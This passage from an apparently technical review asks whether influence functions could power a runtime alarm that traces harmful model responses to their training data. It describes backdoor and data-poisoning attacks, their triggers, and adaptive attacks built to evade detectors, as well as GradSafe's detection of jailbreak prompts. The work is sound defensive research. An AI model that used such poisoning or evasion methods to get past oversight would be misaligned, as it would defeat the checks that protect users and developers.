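They tested six kinds of attack on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 50 per cent for random guessing. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across attacks. The two right-hand columns show results for a detector trained only on the simplest attack and tested on the other five.

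| Images | Attacks seen in training | Unseen attacks, all network layers | Unseen attacks, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95–100% | 70–93% | 87–99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75–100% | 64–90% | 70–93% |
| SVHN | 96–100% | 76–92% | 90–98% |

The detector matched or beat three rivals, often by only a point or two, in 15 of 18 comparisons on attacks it had trained on. The rivals used the network's internal activity without influence scores, so the scores did add some information. But the detector that used every layer lost much of its accuracy on new attacks, which suggests it had partly learned features specific to the one attack it had trained on. A provider who wanted to catch unfamiliar kinds of misuse would face the same problem.

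Cohen and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker who knew how it worked and had the training data, but not the detector's parameters. This attacker altered each image so that the classifier got it wrong while its embedding stayed close to the training images that had supported the right answer. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95 to 90.81 per cent, and on CIFAR-100 it rose. On SVHN, it fell from 94.65 to 75.21 per cent. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the SVHN drop overstates the detector's weakness, because the new attack fooled the classifier on only 46 per cent of the images, down from 96 per cent, and those may have been the hardest cases. The attack targeted only one of the features the detector uses, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

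The method was also slow. During testing, Cohen and colleagues scored only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images for each input, and they wrote that deployment would need much faster computation, especially in real-time systems.

Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, applied the method to text. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, as a classifier and attacked it with typing errors or synonyms. In one film review, changing "alien visits" to "alien trips" and "appropriate depth" to "adequate depth" changed the classification from positive to negative.

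Half of the texts in Tonni and Dras's tests were altered. On film reviews, the detector was right about every text in the typing-error test and 90 per cent of the time with synonyms. On a harder task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it was right 74.5 and 73.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Tonni and Dras also compared how useful influence scores and nearest neighbours were for detection. In three of the four settings, the influential training texts for a normal input were easier to tell apart from those for its altered version than the nearest neighbours were. With synonyms on the harder task, there was no difference. They scored only a random sample of 6,000 training texts for each input, but still named the amount of computation needed for influence scores as their main limitation.

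These detectors look for inputs that have fooled a classifier. But a user can persuade a chat model to write the toxin recipe without fooling it. The model may interpret the request correctly and draw on the expected training data, in which case the influential examples would match the nearest neighbours.

### Poisoned training data and its targets

Hammoudeh and Lowd wanted to identify the inputs targeted by attacks on training data, without knowing the attack in advance. In data poisoning, an attacker slips a few harmful examples into the training set to make the model mislabel a particular input. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a single altered pixel. Their approach is closer to the proposed check because it relies on an input's connection to particular training data.

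Ordinary influence scores failed even on an easy version of the task. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so the planted zeros were clearly responsible. But when they used influence functions to rank the training images by influence on a new zero, the ranking's AUPRC was 0.029, barely above the 0.015 of a random ranking.

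The zeros were so easy to learn that their loss was often thousands of times smaller than that of the photographs. This made their gradients smaller too, so they received low influence scores. A dangerous document that a language model has learned very well could drop down the ranking for the same reason.

The remedy is to ignore the gradients' lengths and compare only their directions. Hammoudeh and Lowd save copies of the model at several points t during training and compute

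GAS(z, r) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) · cos(∇L(z; θₜ), ∇L(r; θₜ))

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity, z is a training example, and r is the input with the model's answer. θₜ are the parameters at point t, ηₜ is the learning rate (the size of the training steps at that point), and b is the number of examples per step. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If r has the gradient (1, 0), a well-learned planted example has (0.01, 0) and an ordinary example has (3, 4), then the dot products with r's gradient are 0.01 for the planted example and 3 for the ordinary one. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the planted example ranks first by cosine. In the experiment with the zeros, GAS reached an AUPRC of 0.977.

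The drawback is that GAS no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. It contains no Hessian, and its size does not predict how much removing an example would change the loss. This may help an alarm, though. When either of two clusters is enough to teach the model a behavior, removing one changes little, but the gradients of examples in both can still point in the same direction as the response's gradient.

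For most inputs, the GAS scores of the clean training examples form something close to a bell curve. For an input that an attacker has targeted, the planted examples form a separate bump far to the right, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call a heavy upper tail. Their detector ranks inputs by the tail score defined above. They tested it on four published attacks:

| Attack | Planted examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
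| Speech backdoor | 30 recordings per digit, alongside 3,000 clean ones | A burst of noise makes the model hear the next digit up |
| Image backdoor | 150 of 10,000 images | Altered pixels or faint noise change the label |
| Text poisoning | 50, alongside 67,349 clean film-review texts | The model misjudges one chosen review |
| Image poisoning | 50 of 25,000 images | The model mislabels one chosen photograph |

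The detector found the targets almost perfectly in the first three attacks. In the image-poisoning attack, each test had a single target, so the AUPRC was 1 divided by the target's rank. The detector's mean AUPRC was above 0.8, so the target usually ranked first. The text classifier had 125 million parameters, and a full analysis of one input took hours on an old graphics card.

Hammoudeh and Lowd then removed the training examples with the highest anomaly scores and retrained until the model labelled the target correctly. Their results show that these examples caused the errors. The corrected label is weak evidence of this, because the procedure ends only when the attack on the target has failed. The small amount of clean data they had to remove is stronger evidence. In the text attack, they removed 99.6 per cent of the planted examples and 0.02 per cent of the clean ones. In the speech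 attack, cleaning up after a single target cut the attack's success on all targets from 100 to 4.7 per cent.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They modified the image-poisoning attack, on which the detector had done worst, so that the planted images would both change the label and have low GAS scores. The detector's mean AUPRC fell from 0.86 to 0.78, which corresponds to an average rank of 1.28 for the target instead of 1.16. But computational limits constrained the attack. Computing the exact effect of each change on GAS was infeasible, so they used an approximation, which needed so much memory that they had to plant 40 images instead of 50.

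All these figures describe rankings. Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked inputs against one another because the tail scores of normal inputs vary with the model, the data and the technical settings. A runtime check has to apply a fixed cut-off to responses one at a time, which is harder than ranking the worst case first.

### Starting from a known failure

A more recent method works in the opposite direction, from one output that developers already know to be bad to the training data behind it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, a paper that a journal published as *Delta-Influence* (2026), take an image that a poisoned classifier has mislabelled and disturb it. They blur, rotate or recolour it, pair it with a random label, and compute every training example's influence again. For each disturbance, they record

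Δ = influence after the disturbance − influence before it

The influence of the poisoned examples drops sharply after nearly every disturbance, because the disturbance breaks their link to the error. The influence of clean examples doesn't change consistently. Li and colleagues call the drop "influence collapse" and flag a training example if its influence collapses in nearly all the trials. For instance, with ten disturbances, a tolerance of two and a cut-off of −5, the rule would flag an example whose influence fell by more than 5 in nine of the ten.

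The Δ-Influence paper compares its method with EK-FAC, a standard way of approximating influence functions in neural networks. In a CIFAR-10 test with an invisible trigger pattern, both methods found all 500 poisoned images. Precision was 2.9 per cent for EK-FAC and 13.3 per cent for Δ-Influence, so even Δ-Influence flagged more than six clean images for every poisoned one. This is acceptable if developers only want to repair a model, because retraining without a few thousand clean images does little damage. Removing the images flagged by Δ-Influence and retraining brought the attack's success rate below 5 per cent in all six of the main tests, compared with three of six for EK-FAC.

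A runtime check cannot use the method as it stands, because the method starts with an output that someone has already identified as bad. Li and colleagues suggest finding such outputs through internal stress tests, outside researchers hired to attack the model, or software that monitors user interactions for anomalies. That monitoring is roughly what the runtime check is supposed to do. Disturbing a response and watching its influence scores might still be useful as a second stage, after another detector has flagged the response. But the experiments involved only image classifiers, and a chat response has no single label to swap for a random one.

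### GradSafe and its reference prompts

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to detect prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a language model. It is easy to mistake for an attribution check because it also compares gradients. The method takes two unsafe and two safe prompts, pairs each with the answer "Sure", and computes the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. It then cuts the gradient into the rows and columns of the model's parameter matrices, about 2.5 million slices in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It keeps the slices in which the unsafe prompts' gradients resemble one another and the safe prompts' gradients do not, and stores the average unsafe gradient for each.

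To check a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure" as well, computes the gradient, and takes its cosine with the stored gradient in each selected slice. It flags the prompt if the average cosine exceeds 0.25. For example, cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three slices average 0.4, so GradSafe would flag the prompt.

GradSafe's calculation is similar to that of GAS, but it uses none of the model's training examples. A high score means that training the model to answer "Sure" to the new prompt would change its parameters in much the same direction as training it to answer "Sure" to the two unsafe reference prompts. The score doesn't show whether the model can write a toxin recipe, because GradSafe doesn't use the model's response. To turn it into an attribution check, developers would have to replace "Sure" with the model's actual response and replace the reference gradients with those of clusters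 of dangerous training examples.

### Why tampering is easier to detect than ordinary harm

Poisoning leaves a concentrated trace because the attacker can usually plant only a few examples, while the rest of the training data supports the correct answer. Each planted example must therefore have an unusually strong influence on the target to change the answer. But when someone asks a chat model for a toxin recipe, much of the ordinary data on chemistry and botany may support the answer, so no small group of documents needs such a strong influence.

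Hammoudeh and Lowd name three conditions under which they expect their detector to fail, and ordinary harmful answers can meet any of them. One is that the attack uses too few examples for the chosen κ. If κ is 10 and a recipe depends on three forum posts, the tenth-largest score may look normal. In their speech tests on two pairs of digits, the detector's AUPRC fell from 0.96 with 30 planted recordings per digit to 0.80 with 10.

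The detector may also fail when planted examples make up a large part of the training data, such as a tenth, because they are then too common to count as outliers. The biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out were nearly that common, so the detector could miss an answer about a pathogen that drew on all of them for the same reason.

The remaining condition is that the planted examples look no more influential than clean ones. An attacker has to make a deliberate effort to meet it, as in the adaptive test. But a recipe that the model pieces together from harmless reference books could meet it without that effort, if its links to those books are no stronger than an ordinary gardening or chemistry answer's would be.

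The abnormal-pattern rule is therefore best suited to planted behaviour, such as a backdoor. The dangerous-share rule doesn't need the influence to be concentrated in a few documents. If 60,000 documents in a dangerous cluster each had an influence of 0.0001 on the recipe, their total would be 6, the same as the poisons forum's in the example, although none would stand out. But the alarm would then depend on the sum of tens of thousands of tiny estimates, and a consistent error of 0.0001 in each could double the total or reduce it to zero.

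## How accurately influence estimates find the relevant data in language models

An alarm that adds up tens of thousands of influence scores can work only if the scores are roughly right. Koh and Liang could check their scores against the results of retraining because their models were tiny. Retraining a large language model many times is too expensive, so the evidence comes partly from small models and partly from indirect tests on larger ones.

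### Checking the scores by retraining

The standard measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, S₁ to Sₘ, each containing, for example, 1 per cent of it.
2. For each subset, predict how much the loss on a response would change without it, by adding up its members' influence scores.
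3. Train the model again without the subset and measure the actual change.
4. Compare the order of the predictions with the order of the actual changes.

In symbols, with I(z, r) for the influence score of example z on response r:

predicted(S) = (1/n) Σ I(z, r), summed over the examples z in S

actual(S) = L(r; θ without S) − L(r; θ)

LDS = ρ( [predicted(S₁), …, predicted(Sₘ)], [actual(S₁), …, actual(Sₘ)] )

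Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers usually average the LDS over many responses.

If a method predicts rises of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for five subsets, and retraining gives 0.02, 0.01, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.09, the LDS is 0.8 even though every prediction is at least five times the true value. The dangerous-share rule would be unaffected if every prediction were too large by the same factor, but here the factor ranges from 5 to 20.

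The test is also easier in one respect because the subsets are random. When each subset contains 1 per cent of the data, two particular documents appear together in only about one in 10,000 subsets. A method could therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about two documents that can substitute for each other.

Researchers can also remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and check whether the model performs worse than it does after random removals. This tests the top of the ranking, which matters most for tracing a single response. Another option is to plant or withhold data of a known kind and count how much of it appears among the top-ranked examples, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did with their handwritten zeros. This shows whether a method finds the right kind of data, but not whether its scores are the right size.

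### Making the Hessian tractable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which is far too large to store or invert. Researchers usually begin by replacing it with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that this matrix comes from approximating the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their current values. It never has negative curvature, so with damping it always has an inverse, even if training stopped early. However, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes move the estimate away from its original target, the leave-one-out effect.

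The Gauss-Newton matrix is just as large, so it also has to be approximated. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) ignores interactions between the network's layers. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input and an error signal from the layer's output, and K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this lets K-FAC replace a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each.

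The independence assumption can be quite wrong. Take a single weight for which a and δ are both 0 on half of the training examples and both 2 on the other half. The true curvature is the average of (aδ)², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ² and gets 4. EK-FAC, an improved version, remeasures the curvature along each direction K-FAC found, and here it gets 8. But it keeps those directions even if the true curvature has different principal directions.

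*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the gradients' autocorrelation, a matrix of the average products of their entries. TrackStar computes these gradients using the words that came next in the training text, whereas K-FAC draws the next words from the model's own predictions. The resulting estimate only loosely approximates the Hessian. TrackStar also mixes in the autocorrelation of the gradients for the queries, which are the outputs to be traced, so that features common to all of them, such as the wording of a question template, count for less. A runtime check would need a sample of typical responses to compute this, and chat responses share much less wording than test questions do. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, so like the GAS score,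 it cannot predict how much a removal would change the loss.

Even the gradients are too long to store for every training example. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers per example for a model with 8 billion parameters. With a fully random matrix of this size, the typical error in a cosine near zero would be about 0.004, which is negligible for a document with a cosine of 0.5 but 40 times the true value for one with a cosine of 0.0001.

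*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compared several methods of approximating influence on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the training data. EK-FAC predicted the retraining results best among the methods that can also handle models with billions of parameters.

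### Early results on large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply EK-FAC to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They searched only a small part of the training data for a small number of queries. They found that larger models rely on text that is more abstractly related to the output than smaller models do. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, conclude from the same work that surface features of the text affect the influence scores more than its meaning does.

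Chang and colleagues searched much more data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and asked it to complete 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. In one test, they used each method to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact, of which there were only 2.5 on average. TrackStar did this better than earlier gradient-based methods but worse than BM25, which just counts shared words.

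A passage can state a fact without having taught it to the model, so this result doesn't prove that TrackStar was wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much more likely the fact became. By this measure, TrackStar beat BM25. Many of its top passages did not state the fact but reinforced a common name or the expected type of answer. However, one extra step is a weak substitute for retraining, much as the plain dot product is a weak substitute for the full influence score.

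The same experiments show that a small test can mislead. Chang and colleagues also tried TRAK, an older method based on random projection, and scored it by averaging 1/rank for the first correct sentence. With about 300 wrong candidates per fact, TRAK scored 0.401, equivalent to the first correct sentence usually ranking second or third. Among all 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001, equivalent to a rank of about 1,000. Chang and colleagues mainly blame TRAK's choice of gradient and its lack of length scaling, but these flaws had little visible effect until the pool of candidates grew.

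Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to rank a sample of 5 million training documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. These figures may understate the method's accuracy, because the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens and could have missed the relevant documents. The models had also answered half of the factual questions wrongly.

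For the mathematical questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were in the sample. The top documents often demonstrated a method instead, such as code or a formula for the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to influence other questions of the same type. Individual documents also had less influence than they did for factual questions. These results may accurately describe how the models work, but they are a problem for a runtime check. If a model calculates the yield of a toxin extraction step by step, ordinary arithmetic lessons might get the highest scores.

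Ruis and colleagues generated the answers with models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but took the curvature and the documents' gradients from the models before fine-tuning. They therefore assumed that fine-tuning doesn't change the curvature correction, which is another simplification that any check on a chat model would face.

They did find some direct support for EK-FAC. When they removed the examples with the highest EK-FAC influence estimates from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or examples chosen using gradient similarity.

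### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their experiments to establish beforehand which pretraining documents had taught the model an answer, which none of the experiments above did. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. If only the first model answered a test question correctly, they concluded that it had learned the answer from the removed sentences, and checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly.

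The experiments used GPT-2-style models with 125 or 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. To save computation, they ranked about 5 million sentences instead of the whole training set. They compared three methods: K-FAC, a simplified version of TrackStar, and GradSim, which leaves out the Hessian and takes the cosine of two projected gradients.

The grammar tests used pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it assigned the correct one a higher probability. For facts, the model had to rank the right answer first among up to 60 candidates in three wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only facts whose two terms, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

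The table gives the results for their largest models. It shows the precision of the best of the three methods, measured as the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property.

| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
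| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was usually the weakest. Even 26 per cent is far better than chance, because the sentences about any one fact make up a tiny part of the data. But it means that about seven of the top ten sentences did not mention both subjects of the fact.

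BM25, a plain word search, was sometimes better than influence methods. It found the sentences with "himself" and similar words perfectly, and it matched the best influence method on the "Which girls ran?" pattern. It did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

The labels behind these figures are also imperfect. In a hand check of 100 sentences for the "Which girls ran?" pattern, the filter's precision and recall were both only 62 per cent, so some of the hits and errors in the table may be mislabelled. For the "anymore" pattern, the precision is based on only 33 test questions.

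### What survived the deletion of facts

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both subjects of a fact the full model knew. They also removed sentences that mentioned just one of them, unless that subject appeared at least 30,000 times. This fairly thorough deletion lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points for the model trained on openly licensed text and 3.2 points for the one trained on Wikipedia.

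However, these small drops are net figures. The full model trained on openly licensed text got 113 of the 601 facts right. The filtered model missed 52 of those but got 30 others right. With Wikipedia, the full model got 659 of 3,221 right, and the filtered one missed 261 of those but got 158 others right. The filtered models thus missed 46 and 40 per cent of the facts that the full models had got right. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that many of the gains came from weaker competition among the candidate answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for instance, "Prague" could rank first as the capital of the Czech Republic.

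More than half of the known facts survived, so they had support beyond the deleted sentences. A model could have inferred some answers from related facts or from how common each candidate answer was. If a harmful answer has similar indirect support, an attribution method could find every document that states it and still miss much of what makes the model likely to give it.

### Partly relevant sentences

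Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-ranked sentences without the full grammatical pattern contained part of it, so many of these apparent errors were not random. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the reflexive pronoun but still links a boy to a masculine word.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences that K-FAC selected for the Wikipedia model. Only 19 per cent contained both subjects of the fact, while 66 per cent contained just one, such as Paris without France. About 22 per cent were fragments without a full verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Between 4 and 9 per cent stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of a different country.

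A researcher studying how models learn could reasonably count much of this as success, but it creates a labeling problem for an alarm. The top documents for a toxin recipe could be botanical notes that name the plant, or instructions for extracting vanilla. Both may have made the recipe more likely, but neither belongs in a cluster labeled dangerous.

Adding up scores over a cluster might still work where the top ten fails. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, sentences with the property had higher average scores than the rest in most combinations of pattern, method and amount of training data. K-FAC on reflexive pronouns was among the exceptions.

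### The missing wrong answer

The precision figures in the table, and these group averages, depend on information that a runtime check would not have. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by a contrastive score:

contrast(z) = I(z, correct sentence) − I(z, wrong sentence)

A story about boys might have an influence of 5 on both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", while a sentence containing "himself" has an influence of 3 on the first and 1 on the second. The story ranks first if only influence on the correct sentence counts. The contrast, which subtracts influence on the incorrect sentence from influence on the correct one, is 0 for the story and 2 for the other sentence. Subtracting removes the effect of the shared subject matter and leaves the difference in grammar.

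This requires a wrong alternative that is otherwise identical, and someone has to know which of the two is correct. A runtime check has only the model's response. Developers could compare a suspected toxin recipe with a refusal, but the two would differ in almost every word, so subtraction would not separate the danger from the plant, the chemistry and the writing style. To write a better alternative, they would have to know which part of the response was dangerous, which is what the check is meant to find out.

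The loss would be more serious in some cases than in others. Ranking by the correct answer alone gave fairly similar results for facts and for two of the grammatical patterns, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it was not enough for reflexive pronouns and the "anymore" pattern. They also tested precision only on questions that the filtered model had failed, to make sure that the answers depended on the removed data, and nobody could select live responses in this way.

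### Following the whole training run

The methods so far estimate the effect of a training example from the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, goes back through the training run. It gives every training example a weight and calculates how a tiny change in that weight would have passed through each training step to the final loss.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how each example's effect can be traced back through training. It starts at θ = 0 and takes one step on each of two examples, with a learning rate of 0.5. The losses are ½(θ − 1)² for the first example and ½(θ − 3)² for the second. The first step moves θ to 0.5, and the second moves it to 1.75. The second example therefore contributed 1.25, while the first contributed only 0.25 because the second step halved its original effect of 0.5. Retraining confirms both contributions, giving θ = 1.5 without the first example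 and 0.5 without the second. But removing both examples lowers θ by 1.75, while their contributions add up to only 1.5. MAGIC can miss the effect of removing several examples in the same way, because it follows the training run exactly but still adds up separate effects.

MAGIC works backwards through training and needs the model's state at every step, but saving every state would take too much storage. REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves only some of the states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. This works only if the data order and all other random choices stay fixed.

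Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and removed random 1 per cent subsets of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC reached an average LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK, which need less computation, did no better than guessing. Part of this gap arises because the test concerns one particular training run, whereas the older methods estimate the average effect over many runs with different random seeds. MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because its straight-line approximation is less accurate further from the original training set.

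MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Standard training often isn't smooth. A simple remedy is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot trace anything back to the data used in those steps.

The main obstacle to a runtime check is that every response needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to spread that compute over many queries. One pass can return the influence scores for any weighted mixture of queries. Their method, SPELL, measures a limited number of mixtures and estimates each query's scores from the part that those mixtures capture. If a query's true scores for two training examples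 are (3, 4) and the measurements capture only the first, the estimate is (3, 0). Its length is 3 instead of 5, and Chen and colleagues show that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) would be roughly 0.6.

One test used 500 queries on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.995 with a separate pass for each query, but fell to 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50.

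A live service would do worse if it could not include each new response in the mixtures. One of Chen and colleagues' baselines, which measured 50 of the 500 queries exactly and estimated the rest from them, gives an idea of how much worse. Its average LDS was 0.27, but the 50 measured queries would have scored close to 1, so the other 450 must have averaged only about 0.19. Estimates for responses about an unusual toxin might be even less accurate if those responses resembled none of the measured queries.

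### The size of the tested models

The most convincing tests, which compare the scores with actual retraining, mostly involve small models or only the fine-tuning stage.

| Source | Largest language model | Main test of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters | Retraining on parts of the fine-tuning data |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | 356 million | Retraining from scratch without a known property |
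| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion | Retraining on parts of the fine-tuning data |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | Facts stated in the top passages, and one extra training step |
| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion | Agreement with EK-FAC |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | Answers found in the top 500 documents |

Heo and colleagues tested methods by their agreement with EK-FAC because, on GPT-2, the methods whose rankings agreed most closely with it also tended to best predict the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 or 0.95, depending on how they measured agreement. But at 32 billion parameters, comparing methods with EK-FAC cannot detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

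The training sets differ in size even more than the models do. Sindlinger and colleagues used at most 5.6 billion tokens, while OLMoTrace searches the training data of an open model trained on about 800 times as many. TRAK did far worse on the larger pool of Wikipedia sentences, so good results on small pools are weak evidence that a method would work on trillions of tokens.

It is also unclear whether the estimates become more or less useful as models get larger and train on more data. Chang and colleagues found that with more parameters and more training, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact in question. Ruis and colleagues, however, found the answer in the top-ranked documents less often for the larger of their two models. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, precision on reflexive pronouns was much higher for models trained on less data.

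## How stable influence estimates are

Influence estimates can be unstable in three ways. A document's score can change when developers adjust a setting of the method, even though the model stays the same. The document's true effect can change when they retrain the model with a different random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. And the effect that the scores predict may not appear when someone changes the training data.

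### Damping, depth and regularisation

Changing only the damping constant can change a ranking. The two-parameter model from the first section has Hessian entries of 4 and 0.5, and damping adds λ to both. The scores of the three training examples change as follows.

| Training example | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| C | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

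With λ = 1, C's score becomes positive, and with λ = 5, A overtakes B.

The model's design and training also affect how far the scores can be trusted. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They began with a network small enough to compute its Hessian exactly, which rules out Hessian approximations as the source of error. Training it without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

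On handwritten digits, the correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. But there was no simple rule, since several networks gave better estimates on colour photographs without weight decay. Accuracy also varied between test images in the same network, from 0.92 to 0.38, so a provider could not use a good average to identify which responses have reliable scores.

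On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was a poor test of the estimates there. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a larger change than removing a single image could plausibly cause.

### The question that influence functions answer

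In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that influence functions mostly give accurate estimates, but of a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect. They traced the mismatch to five sources. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas an influence function describes small changes around the trained model's parameters. Damping keeps the parameters near their current values. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The linear approximation and the approximation of the inverse Hessian add further errors, but for most networks these two were at least ten times smaller than the other three.

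The quantity that remains is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the finished model's parameters. The PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Dᵢ measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. For a language model, minimising this term amounts to training on the finished model's predicted probabilities instead of the actual next words. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last keeps the parameters close to the finished model's values. The question is then how the loss on the response would change if someone made the finished model unlearn z while disturbing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

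Suppose a one-parameter model is learning the average of 100 numbers. The average is 2, but training stops early at 1.5. Removing one of the numbers, a 3, and then training to the end raises the parameter to 1.99. The extra training alone would have raised it to 2, so the rise hides the small downward effect of removing the 3. With λ = 0, the PBRF measures that effect on the model as it stood at 1.5, giving a fall of 0.015 to 1.485. The influence function gives the same answer.

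Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images, one at a time, from the data used to train networks on handwritten digits. The table shows how the influence estimates correlated with three versions of the true effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
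| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, most of the retraining correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Agreement with the PBRF was weaker for rankings, at 0.52 for LeNet. Bae and colleagues also tested a small two-layer language model, where stopping training before the minimum was the largest source of mismatch. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

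The PBRF suits a runtime check in one respect, because it concerns the model in use rather than one that developers might have trained. If unlearning the poisons forum would make this model worse at writing the toxin recipe, that could justify flagging the response and holding it for review. But it wouldn't show that deleting the forum before training would have prevented the response, since the model might have learned the recipe from another cluster.

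The damping constant is also part of the PBRF's definition. The rankings for λ = 0 and λ = 5 in the earlier table can both be correct, because λ sets how freely the model's parameters can move. Developers would have to choose λ by testing which value best separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

### What changes with the random seed

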